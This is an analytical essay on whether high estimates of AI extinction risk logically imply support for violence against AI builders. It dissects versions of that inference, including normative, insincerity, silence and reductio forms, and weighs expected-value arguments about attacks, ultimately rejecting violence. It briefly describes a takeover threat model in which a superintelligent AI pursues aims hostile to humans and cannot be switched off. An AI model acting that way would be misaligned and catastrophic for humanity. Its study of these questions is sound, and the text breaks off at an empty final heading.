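# The argument that high estimates of AI extinction risk logically imply support for violence

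## The claim and the terms it uses

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. The concern is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Companies train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the finished system will aim at. People who worry about extinction think that a system much more capable than its makers could end up with aims incompatible with human survival, and that by then humans would be unable to switch it off. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk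 of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Some people who hear these warnings make the disputed inference that anyone who gives extinction from AI a high probability should support violence to stop it. A social media user called phrygian told an opponent of superintelligence, "your views justify violence of any kind." *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected this post and others like it in April 2026. Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and he rejects violence as immoral and ineffective. Almost all the prominent people who share his fear also reject violence, so others usually make the inference as an accusation against them.

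### What p(doom) covers

People in this debate often give their estimate as a "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. The term started as slang among online enthusiasts for probability and rationality and reached the newspapers in 2023. Some people use "doom" to mean the death of all humans, while others include any comparably permanent outcome, such as a future in which people survive but machines hold all the power.

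The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 its organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A respondent could have answered 50% while thinking extinction very unlikely, because the question also covered humans surviving as powerless dependants. Other writers often drop the distinction when they repeat the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, gives 14.4% as the researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years, though that question also included disempowerment. It also lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. In 2023 Christiano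 gave roughly that probability to humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to most or all humans dying.

Estimates also differ in whether they come with an "if". An unconditional estimate is a forecast of what will happen, all things considered. A conditional one gives the chance of extinction supposing that someone builds superintelligence. Leaving aside the small chance that some lesser AI kills everyone, the two are related like this:

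P(extinction from AI) ≈ P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(extinction, if someone builds it)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance that it would kill everyone if built. Their unconditional estimate of extinction from superintelligence this century is 57%. If governments then agreed on a ban and the person lowered the chance of anyone building it to 10%, the unconditional estimate would fall to 9.5%, even though they still thought superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone if built.

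The most famous of the high estimates is conditional. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, with anything like present methods, the death of everyone is close to certain. They also campaign for an international ban, which would make little sense if they thought that nothing could stop superintelligence from being built. People who argue that high estimates imply support for violence often drop the condition. One of the posts that thezvi reproduces portrays the worried side as declaring that AI "is going to literally kill your children and all future humans". This presents a warning about a choice as a prediction of certain death, from which it is easier to infer support for desperate measures.

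### How high the estimates are

Few people are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but estimates that would alarm anyone in another industry are common, including at the companies that build AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put his personal, unconditional probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI developers are more worried.

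Individual estimates span almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95% and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, above 80%. Two pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, give 20% and 10 to 20% respectively. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10 to 25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the probability is effectively zero. The differing definitions explain part of this spread, but there is also plenty of real disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to learn why they disagree and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the central ideas of AI safety research.

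Forecasters whose reputations depend on their accuracy across a wide range of questions give much lower estimates. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the prediction platform Metaculus, where the mean forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. The AI figure is unconditional, so it already allows for the possibility that people slow down, agree on rules or never build superintelligence.

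In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event where Soares discussed his book and Kestin, a physicist, moderated. They asked for a conditional estimate, in which people were to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The result is no guide to public opinion, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. It does show that audience members, most of them from outside academia, can hold a very high conditional estimate.

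People who draw the inference rarely say how high the probability of extinction must be. They usually apply it to people who think extinction is "likely" or certain, but if the reasoning depends on expected deaths, a much lower probability would be enough. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance to 400 million. On that arithmetic, the inference applies to Hubinger, and also to Amodei, who would then have to support violence against the company he runs. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly observes that industry leaders who have mentioned figures of 10 to 25% keep building regardless. It would be odd if all of them were secretly committed to sabotage, which is a reason to suspect the inference, though it does not yet show which step is wrong.

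### Violence, sabotage and state force

"Violence", like "doom", can mean different things in this argument. Private violence here means unlawful force against people or property by anyone who is not acting for a state, including assault, killing and arson. Sabotage is deliberate damage or interference meant to stop work from going ahead, and it counts as private violence when it destroys things. Protests, lawsuits, harsh criticism and lobbying for new laws do not count as private violence.

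State force is force that governments use or threaten in order to enforce a law or treaty. Every legal ban ultimately depends on it. Yudkowsky was writing about state force when he proposed, in a widely quoted 2023 TIME article, that states be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

People in this debate often shift between these meanings. In 2023 a member of an online forum where many people discuss AI risk asked why violence against AI laboratories was taboo, given that it seemed to be the logical conclusion of Yudkowsky's worldview. The questioner added that "violence" need not be physical and could include any effort to disrupt AI progress, such as coordinated cyber attacks. That is a much broader question than whether to hurt someone. A person could think a cyber attack less wrong than an assault and still have good reasons to oppose both. A hasty reader would mistake someone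 who answered yes to the broader question for a supporter of physical violence.

The phrygian post makes a different leap, from the claim that its target would approve of a military strike on another country to the claim that the same person has no principled objection to "smaller forms of violence". This treats an act of war by a government and a crime by an individual as the same thing at different scales. Most people do not think of them that way. Supporting armed policing, for example, does not commit someone to supporting vigilantes.

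### How the inference spread

Marc Andreessen, an opponent of regulation and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an influential early version of the argument in "Why AI Will Save the World", published on the firm's website in June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. Andreessen described the "true believers" in killer AI as people whose proposals ranged from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. Their precautionary stance, he wrote, might require a great deal of physical violence and death. He objected that they offered no testable hypothesis, and he questioned their motives because their position was so extreme and "already calling for physical violence". He suggested that some wanted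 to look important, that others were paid to be afraid, and that the movement had become an apocalypse cult of a kind that can end in bloodshed.

Andreessen treated the violence as a reason not to let the believers' views determine the future of laws and society. But the measures he listed, a ban and military strikes, are acts of governments. His comparison with cults suggested private attacks, but he quoted nobody who called for them. His charge that the believers have no testable hypothesis is a separate objection, which would be just as strong if they were all pacifists.

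The person who asked the forum question that same year seemed puzzled rather than hostile, and the replies were patient. One respondent pointed out that committed vegans believe factory farming is an atrocity on an enormous scale, yet hardly any of them attack farmers, and saw no reason to expect anything different from people who worry about AI. Another had only ever heard the argument for violence as something that other people's views supposedly implied, and had never heard anyone sincerely make it for themselves.

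The inference spread much more widely after the April 2026 attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Lozano and Oyekanmi 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, Associated Press). In a post quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The investor Garry Tan called it "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. Both phrases could mean either that a belief logically commits a person to violence or that it tends to cause violence in a few unstable people. Evidence that a belief has this effect is not evidence that it logically commits anyone to violence.

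Opponents of regulation such as Andreessen are the most visible users of the inference, which they raise as an objection to discredit the belief or embarrass the people who hold it. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, a blog post from the side that fears extinction, nablatheta puts the share of people who raise it in good faith at "approximately 0%". That is too low, as a comment beneath the post shows. The commenter, an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, asked whether violence might at least give people a little more time if danger were imminent and international cooperation hopeless. They saw honour in refusing, but thought the refusal needed extra steps of reasoning that the worry about AI does not itself provide.

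Readers like this one take the risk seriously, dislike the conclusion and want to know which premise to give up. Taunts about cowardice don't help them, and neither does simply condemning violence, because they already condemn it.

The very few believers who commit violence matter disproportionately, because a single attack can persuade onlookers that the inference describes how believers really think. But an attacker may accept the inference even if it is invalid, or may have turned to violence for some other reason.

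## Four arguments that start from the same premise

Critics who say that a high estimate of AI extinction risk implies support for violence draw four different conclusions: that the believer should support violence, that the believer is insincere, that people should stop voicing the belief, or that the belief is false. Each conclusion needs its own support, so refuting one may not refute the others.

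A single post can contain several of these arguments. In one example from Mowshowitz's collection, João Camargo told the writer Andy Masley that no one believed Masley really thought AI leaders would probably bring about human extinction, which is a charge of insincerity. Camargo then said that if this were true, "assassinations are clearly justified", which is a claim about what the belief would permit. Masley could answer the claim about assassination and still face the charge of insincerity.

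### The argument that believers should support violence

The normative argument says what a believer ought to do. People usually give it a single premise:

1. You believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Therefore, you should support violence to stop it.

In another post from the collection, Trey Goff mocked people who warn of extinction but condemn "any violence committed in order to stop that from happening", and told them to have the courage of their convictions. A user called L3 Tweet Engineer asked the activist Holly Elmore why she was tweeting rather than attacking a data centre if stopping AI mattered so much.

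An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is invalid. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates why by asking how certain a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. A commenter on the essay objected that this would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on how AI develops. The commenter proposed comparing the attacker to someone who tries to end cancer by bombing nuclear power plants.

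A single case with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that an argument is invalid, and the puppy example is one, though the point about persuasion is fair. The example does not show that violence against AI companies would be equally useless, which is a question of fact.

Goff's phrase "in order to stop that from happening" takes for granted that violence could stop it. Camargo made the same assumption in writing of preventing someone "by force" from causing extinction. Once the hidden assumptions are on the page, the argument has five premises:

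1. AI will probably kill everyone unless development stops.
2. A violent act open to the believer would lower that probability.
3. No less harmful act would do as well.
4. No moral rule forbids the act.
5. The believer may act on their own judgement of premises 1 to 4.

Therefore, the believer should support the act.

The argument needs every premise. Someone who accepts the forecast but thinks an attack would not change the risk, or would increase it, has no reason to support the attack. This is why Yudkowsky's reply directly disputes premise 2, the effectiveness premise. Someone who thinks campaigning for a treaty would work better rejects premise 3. A pacifist rejects premise 4 even if they accept the first three. Premise 5 matters because a person can be wrong about any of the others, and a society where people killed based on their own forecasts would be dangerous even if some of the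 forecasts were right.

Even all five together don't quite establish an obligation to attack. An attacker would risk death or decades in prison, and people disagree about how much anyone must sacrifice for others. A critic who calls believers cowards for not attacking needs the further premise that morality demands that sacrifice.

A p(doom) supplies only premise 1. It doesn't settle what an attack would achieve, what else might work, what morality allows or who may decide. Even a p(doom) of 100% doesn't imply that someone should try anything on the grounds that nothing could make matters worse. A person who puts the unconditional probability at 100% thinks that nothing anyone does, including violence, will prevent extinction. A person who puts it at 100% only if development continues still hopes to stop development, and an attack that turned governments against a ban would make matters much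 worse.

Some critics fill the gap with self-defence. Campbell, in an essay called *The "Rational" Conclusion*, claims that for anyone who accepts the forecast, stopping the builders is self-defence. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. People may use force against someone who is about to kill them.
2. According to the believer, the people building AI are about to kill everyone.
3. Therefore, according to the believer, people may use force against them.

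Tan attributes the same reasoning to the man accused of attacking Altman's home. He compares the man's choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

Both comparisons assume most of what is in dispute. Law and ordinary morality generally allow force in self-defence only when it is necessary to avert the threat, meaning that it would work and nothing milder would. Anyone who calls an attack self-defence has therefore already accepted premises 2 and 3. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made part of this explicit by defending self-defence "in the absence of recourse", that is, where people have no court or authority to turn to. The trolley problem goes further by stipulating that the lever works, that there is no other way to save the people on the track and that the person at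 the lever knows all this. That leaves only the question of whether it is wrong to kill one person to save the others, whereas nobody contemplating violence against an AI company has those other facts settled in advance.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a hostile essay published after the April attack, criticizes the moral premise. It claims that many people who warn about extinction embrace utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. It argues that for a consistent utilitarian, "the larger the harm, the more extreme the justified response", so the movement's ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action".

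If that is right about their ethics, it removes one obstacle. A utilitarian has no absolute rule against killing, and so might grant premise 4. But a utilitarian still has to work out whether the act would help. Counting only people alive today, and leaving out the victims of the act itself, the sum is:

expected lives saved = 8 billion × (probability of extinction without the act − probability of extinction with it)

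In expectation, an attack that lowered the probability of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives, and one that raised it by the same amount would cause 800,000 deaths. The enormous stakes magnify the benefit of a helpful act and the damage of a harmful one equally, but they don't determine which kind an attack would be. Nate Soares argued in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that high stakes do not turn bad strategies into good ones. The believer's p(doom) limits how much an attack could help, because nobody can cut a 20% risk by more than 20 percentage points, but it does not settle whether an attack would help at all.

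Dossier also asks what believers will do if coalition building fails and democracy proves too slow. The question is reasonable and bears on premise 3, because lawful alternatives might run out. But arson would not necessarily succeed just because petitions had failed.

### The charge of insincerity

The second argument starts from the believer's refusal to support violence:

1. Anyone who really believed that AI would probably kill everyone would support violence to stop it.
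2. You do not support violence.
3. Therefore, you do not really believe it.

This argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its first premise, the sincerity test. The test is a psychological claim about what believers would do, whereas the normative argument is about what they ought to do, and people often fail to do what they think they ought to do.

Critics who use the test do not always notice the difference. A user called bone wrote that the people on LessWrong, a forum where many discuss AI risk, had "no beliefs worth dying or killing for". In a follow-up, bone called them cowards who refuse to do what they believe is needed to save mankind. The two accusations conflict, because calling people cowards for not acting on a belief concedes that they hold it.

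The charge returned after Coxon said in a resignation statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke reports that some people thought this had to be false, because anyone who believed it would be bombing data centres instead of posting online. Goedecke, who is conflicted about the risk, replies that people in this field have explained what they believe and why for more than two decades, even when it sounded like science fiction. That record is evidence of their sincerity, whatever they think about violence. The normative argument doesn't depend on doubting anyone's honesty, and Dossier makes it while granting that the movement's condemnations of violence come across as sincere.

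When critics use both arguments at once, the believer faces a dilemma:

1. Either you support violence or you do not.
2. If you do, you are dangerous and people should stop you.
3. If you do not, you do not believe your own warning and people can ignore it.
4. Therefore, nobody has to take your warning seriously.

Mowshowitz calls this a trap, and critics can fault a believer for any answer. They can treat support for violence as confirming the danger and rejection of it as a sign that the belief is insincere. Silence does not help, since critics also attack people for failing to condemn violence loudly enough. Campbell charges that believers who say violence would not work are showing only tactical restraint, and Camargo told Masley that it is incoherent for believers to say violence would be wrong.

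The verdict is the same whatever the believer says, so the believer's answer cannot be evidence for it. The dilemma also does not show whether AI is dangerous. The way to answer it is to reject its assumption that a sincere believer must favour violence, since a person can be fully convinced of the forecast and still reject any of the other four premises.

The dilemma can harm even people who see through it. A user called Ra preferred looking like "a potentially dangerous radical" to looking like a fraud, especially if the end of the world were near and it was up to them to prevent it. Someone who accepts that these are the only two options has a motive to commit violence just to prove they meant what they said, even if it wouldn't lower the risk.

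Critics could use the same argument against people with the opposite view of AI. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts for faster development have threatened opponents of AI or called for violence against them, reasoning that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a critic asked every enthusiast who expects AI to save millions of patients whether they support violence against regulators, nearly all would presumably say no. It would be silly to conclude that they don't really expect the cures.

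### The demand for silence

Another argument concerns the effects of stating the belief in public:

1. Saying that AI will probably kill everyone makes some listeners more likely to commit violence.
2. People should not say things that make violence more likely.
3. Therefore, people should not say that AI will probably kill everyone.

Shoshana Weissmann gave a plain version after the attack on Altman's home, writing that "those promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this" and that it had to stop. Feiner, in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, quotes more of the statement by Krishnan, the White House adviser. Krishnan wanted believers to consider "what they have helped incite" and said that condemning the attack and calling it irrational was not enough.

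This argument about responsibility could succeed even if the normative one fails. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, and he accepts something close to the argument's first premise. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), he says that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action". He thinks it inappropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attacks and wants an active, continuing effort to prevent radicalisation, but he does not conclude that people should keep quiet.

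People who ask believers to stop also want very different things. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that a sense of looming apocalypse makes people more tolerant of risk and more willing to take extreme action. She asks AI leaders to avoid "doomerism" but considers it absolutely necessary for them to be open about the dangers of their technology. Mowshowitz describes a more extreme demand from critics who reason that because someone who believed the warning might support violence, the speaker must either stop giving it or accept that others may use violence against them. He regards this reasoning as an implicit call for violence. He is willing to discuss requests for milder wording and makes some himself, such as urging worried people to stop calling AI developers murderers, even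 if they think the word accurate. But he defends their right to state a p(doom) or to say that superintelligence would kill everyone.

A general ban on such statements would also apply to the AI industry. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* notes that Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world".

Whether warnings like these have moved anyone to violence is an empirical question, and the best-known case was still at an early stage in the courts in the summer of 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), a judge set the date for the preliminary hearing on 8 July. Even if the warnings are as inflammatory as Weissmann thinks, they could still be true, just as shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre may cause a crush even when the theatre is burning.

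### The argument that the belief must be false

Some critics treat the violent implication as a reason to reject the forecast itself. Their argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a claim, derives something unacceptable from it and so rejects the claim:

1. If AI would probably kill everyone, violence against the people building it would be justified.
2. Violence against them is not justified.
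3. Therefore, it is not true that AI would probably kill everyone.

Few people state the argument this explicitly, perhaps because it looks odd written out. A user called Lewis came close, writing that if someone really thinks Altman is going to commit genocide, it makes sense to try to hurt him, so the idea is either "completely insane" or "totally sensible". Most readers are sure that attacking Altman is not sensible, so being given only these two options pushes them to dismiss the fear as well. Another user, florence, complained that many people seemed committed to believing either that no new technology can threaten humanity's existence or that nobody is allowed to say so when one does.

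Logicians call the underlying mistake an appeal to consequences, which means concluding that a claim is false because its truth, or people's belief in it, would have bad results. A patient makes this mistake by concluding that a tumour is benign because a malignant one would leave the children without a parent. Bad results are not evidence against a claim, but they can be an excellent reason to act or to choose words carefully, so the demand for silence deserves a separate answer.

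Yudkowsky parodies the mistake by taking it to its conclusion. In the parody, someone might use the danger of extinction to argue for unlawful force, so the danger cannot exist. It follows that either no mind more advanced than a human's is possible, or every problem of controlling one will turn out to be easy. Nobody can work out which, but one of them must be true, because the laws of physics guarantee that no true proposition could ever help anyone argue for violence. He then says outright that this reasoning is deranged.

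A careful critic can make a stronger argument than the one he mocks by rejecting a principle because of what it implies, as moral philosophers regularly do. For example, the principle that people should always do whatever saves the most lives seems to imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people are so sure this would be wrong that they reject or qualify the principle. This is a fair way to argue because judgements about particular cases are among the best evidence about moral principles.

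The same method partly works on the five-premise argument. If it is abhorrent to conclude that a believer should attack an AI company, then at least one of the five premises is false. The abhorrence can count against premise 4, that no moral rule forbids the attack, or premise 5, that the believer may act on their own judgement, because both are moral claims. It cannot count against premise 1, which is a forecast about what machines will do. Suppose astronomers calculated that an asteroid would probably hit the Earth, and someone argued that this would justify an atrocity. People who found the atrocity unthinkable would look for the error in the moral reasoning, not in the astronomers' calculation.

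An indirect version of the argument concerns the forecasters' judgement. If a group's reasoning had led most of its members to endorse terrorism, outsiders would have some reason to trust its other conclusions less. But almost all the prominent people who fear extinction from AI reject violence, so this reason for distrust doesn't apply to them.

Believers have to follow the same rule about evidence. Premises 2 and 3 are also claims of fact, and an attack being wrong is not evidence that it would fail. Anyone who says violence would not lower the risk has to show this with evidence about how the AI industry works and how governments and the public respond to attacks.

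## Whether violence would lower the risk

### The stakes and the effect of an act

An attack on an AI company might lower the risk of extinction or raise it, and it could do direct harm either way. A formula for its net expected value takes account of all this:

net expected value = V(a·d1 − b·d2) − h

Here V is the number of lives at stake. With probability a, the attack lowers the risk of extinction by d1, and with probability b, it raises the risk by d2. The last term, h, is the attack's direct harm, counted in lives. The probabilities a and b need not add up to 1, because an attack might leave the risk unchanged.

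Take V to be the eight billion people alive today. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of helping and a 50% chance of backfiring, and that either way it moves the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Then a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and d1 = d2 = 0.001, so the first part of the formula is:

8 billion × (0.0001 − 0.0005) = −3.2 million

The attack loses about 3.2 million expected lives, even before subtracting h. With the two probabilities swapped, the attack has a 50% chance of helping and a 10% chance of backfiring, and it saves 3.2 million expected lives before subtracting h. These numbers are only illustrative.

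V multiplies the term in brackets. If that term is negative, no value of V can make the total positive. Higher stakes can change the total from negative to positive only if the term is positive but tiny, in which case a larger V can lift the benefit above h.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 98% thinks it could fall by up to 98 percentage points but rise by at most 2, which might suggest that desperate people have little to lose by turning to violence. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that a rise from 98% to 99% would still be catastrophic. It would halve humanity's chance of survival and, with eight billion people alive, mean 80 million more expected deaths. The essay adds that violence might also make outcomes worse than extinction more likely, such as futures full of suffering, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

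The critics are right that if the part in brackets were clearly positive, the direct harm would hardly matter to the sum. An attack that killed ten people would save more lives than it took, in expectation, if it lowered the risk by just over one in 800 million. Someone who judged acts only by expected lives saved could not then object to the attack because of the ten deaths. To object, they would need a better alternative, a moral rule against killing, or a reason to distrust their own estimate.

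Ineffectiveness is not Yudkowsky's only objection to violence. According to a comment beneath his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, people have asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it worked. He denied having said so and linked to an older piece called "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, explains that people often stress that violence won't work because that isn't obvious, whereas almost everybody already agrees that it is immoral.

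### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future people, think extinction would be far worse than eight billion deaths because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed, so their V is much larger. If V is ten quadrillion (10^16), the expected loss from the attack that backfires and the expected gain from the one that succeeds both rise from 3.2 million lives to 4 trillion.

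The larger V also makes the direct harm matter even less. An attack that killed ten people would now do more expected good than harm if it lowered the risk by just over one in a quadrillion. Nobody can estimate the consequences of a political act anywhere near that precisely.

Suppose a longtermist thinks an attack has a 10% chance of helping and a 9% chance of backfiring, with the risk again moving by a tenth of a percentage point either way. By that estimate, the attack saves 100 billion expected lives. If the chance of backfiring is really 11%, it loses 100 billion. Whether the attack appears to help depends on a difference of two percentage points in a guess about how governments, companies and the public would react, and nobody can predict those reactions that precisely. Because V is so large, small errors in the least reliable numbers produce enormous apparent gains or losses, so the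 longtermist has learned almost nothing about whether the attack would help.

People who think the danger is high may not be justified in using such a large V. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "High risk, low reward" that when risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. A summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a model that discounts the value of each future century by the chance that humanity has already died out. If the risk is 20% in every century, a humanity that survives this one can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, compared with a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. Thorstad finds that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

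A longtermist can answer this by arguing that AI is a one-time danger and that the risk of extinction would drop to almost nothing once humanity was past it. V could then be as large as before, but it would be just as hard to estimate how likely the attack is to help or backfire.

### Whether stopping one person or company matters

Yudkowsky thinks violence has almost no chance of helping, because other people and companies would continue the work. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced that the work had to stop, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, rival companies would buy the chips it would have bought, since the chipmaker Nvidia already sells everything it can produce. Many scientists are looking for the next advance, and if one of them dropped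 out, someone else would make a different advance a few months later.

He also points out that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill people on the other side of the planet. Driving a company out of one city or country therefore does not protect the people who live there.

Yudkowsky argues that if someone shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and many steps have to happen one after another. He compares this to the impossibility of nine women producing a baby in one month. By contrast, a campaigner who prevents one coal-fired power station from opening leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and preventing two would do about twice as much good.

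AI researchers often defend their jobs with the same reasoning, saying that if they resigned, someone else would replace them. Yudkowsky thinks they are right about that, whether or not it excuses them. Anyone who accepts this defence has little basis for telling people who believe the risk is high that attacking one researcher would save the world.

But people can be replaceable without being perfectly so, and Yudkowsky's phrase "a few months later" allows for a small delay. One commenter on his essay distinguished between saying that individual violence does not help at all and saying that it has a lower expected value than lawful acts, and thought he relied too heavily on the first claim. The criticism is fair. Replaceability makes the possible benefit small, but even a tiny reduction in risk, multiplied by eight billion lives, would outweigh the harm to a few victims. To show that an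 attack would make matters worse overall, Yudkowsky also needs evidence that it could backfire.

His comparison with killing puppies to cure cancer has a similar weakness, because it leaves out why someone might expect an attack to work. The commenter who found it unfair thought an attacker might reason that Altman is helping to drive the race, so getting rid of him would gain time. The commenter called this an impoverished way of seeing things, but wanted Yudkowsky to answer it directly. Another commenter suggested that the attacker hoped to make AI work less attractive, since people want money and prestige but don't want to die violently.

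*Taking political violence seriously*, another LessWrong essay, also calls the puppies a poor analogy, because it is much more reasonable to think that killing a researcher would slow AI development. The essay was prompted by a frightened friend who insisted that superintelligence must be impossible, because if he believed otherwise he would want to kill everyone working on it. Telling him that attacks are as pointless as killing puppies would probably not reassure him, because he needs to know what would happen after an attack.

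### How an attack could raise the risk

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives eighteen short arguments about the consequences of violence, and several describe how an attack could increase the danger. One is securitization, in which officials stop treating AI as a matter for public debate and start treating it as a threat to national security. Decisions about AI would move from open hearings to classified meetings dominated by defence agencies, and people outside government would lose the chance to question those decisions when scrutiny mattered most.

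An attack could also destroy cooperation between the United States and China, which any worldwide limit on AI would need. According to the essay, the Chinese government does not tolerate violence by private groups and would immediately stop dealing with a movement associated with such violence. American politicians would have their own reasons to cancel meetings with people who warned about extinction.

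According to the essay, managers at the companies would cite security to cancel outside audits and classify research. They would keep people who sympathised with the warnings away from senior staff, and employees who raised concerns might come under suspicion as potential attackers. Researchers who wanted to work carefully might avoid the field, leaving it to people more comfortable with risk.

Finally, the essay argues that leaders who feared for their lives would seek safety in a technological lead and deploy their systems sooner. The friend in *Taking political violence seriously* assumed instead that people working on AI would become too scared to continue. Both reactions are possible, and people would probably differ. But if the most cautious researchers were the ones who left, those who stayed would be less likely to slow down on their own or to object when their employer cut corners.

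These predictions are plausible, but the essay attaches no probabilities to them, and the number of arguments doesn't show how strong they are. In the comments, the essay's author admitted leaving out the best case for violence for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That is understandable, but it makes the list one-sided.

Another commenter doubted that the mainstream would suffer much, arguing that any violence would probably come from a separate faction, just as the few environmentalists who turned to sabotage are clearly distinct from ordinary climate campaigners. *You can't trust violence*, written by a campaigner against AI risk after the attack on Altman's home, argues by contrast that a small number of arsons and similar acts put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and made environmentalists as a whole seem more radical than they were. The campaigner expects terrorism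 against supporters of AI to help critics discredit the movement and to give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent.

Some of this happened after the April 2026 attack, though no evidence linked any organisation to it. Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that the two campaign groups were facing questions. Both condemned the violence and said that the suspect had never been a member. Tan nevertheless called him a PauseAI member and blamed an entire ideology for what he was accused of doing. By November, extremism researchers were also examining hostility to AI. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Abrams described anti-technology material on social media as a potential path to radicalisation, but acknowledged that legitimate grievances lay behind much of the public's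 hostility to AI. Her article suggests that people who study security threats have begun to pay attention to AI protest, but it doesn't show that governments have started making AI policy in private.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* went further and predicted that a single act would probably permanently brand the whole movement as extremist. So far that has not happened. Five months after the April attack, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the danger of extinction had become an urgent question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. An attack that killed someone might have done more damage, but this one suggests that the movement can survive an isolated act by a person its leaders immediately disown.

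As further evidence, Yudkowsky points out that some enthusiasts for faster AI development taunt believers in a high extinction risk for not being violent. He argues that these enthusiasts would be afraid of provoking violence if they expected it to slow AI down more than it helped them politically. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone can post a taunt to win an argument without thinking about what would happen if anyone acted on it.

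In *Terrorism is bad actually*, nablatheta gives a more general reason to expect a backlash, which is that people punish political violence because they want disputes settled by argument and would all be worse off if every group with an urgent cause used force. Sympathisers turn away, and the victims become martyrs. On this view, the backlash doesn't depend on whether the attackers are right about AI, since even people who half agreed with them would have a reason to make sure that violence wasn't rewarded. Historical research would be needed to show how reliably this has happened to other movements.

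### The value of a delay

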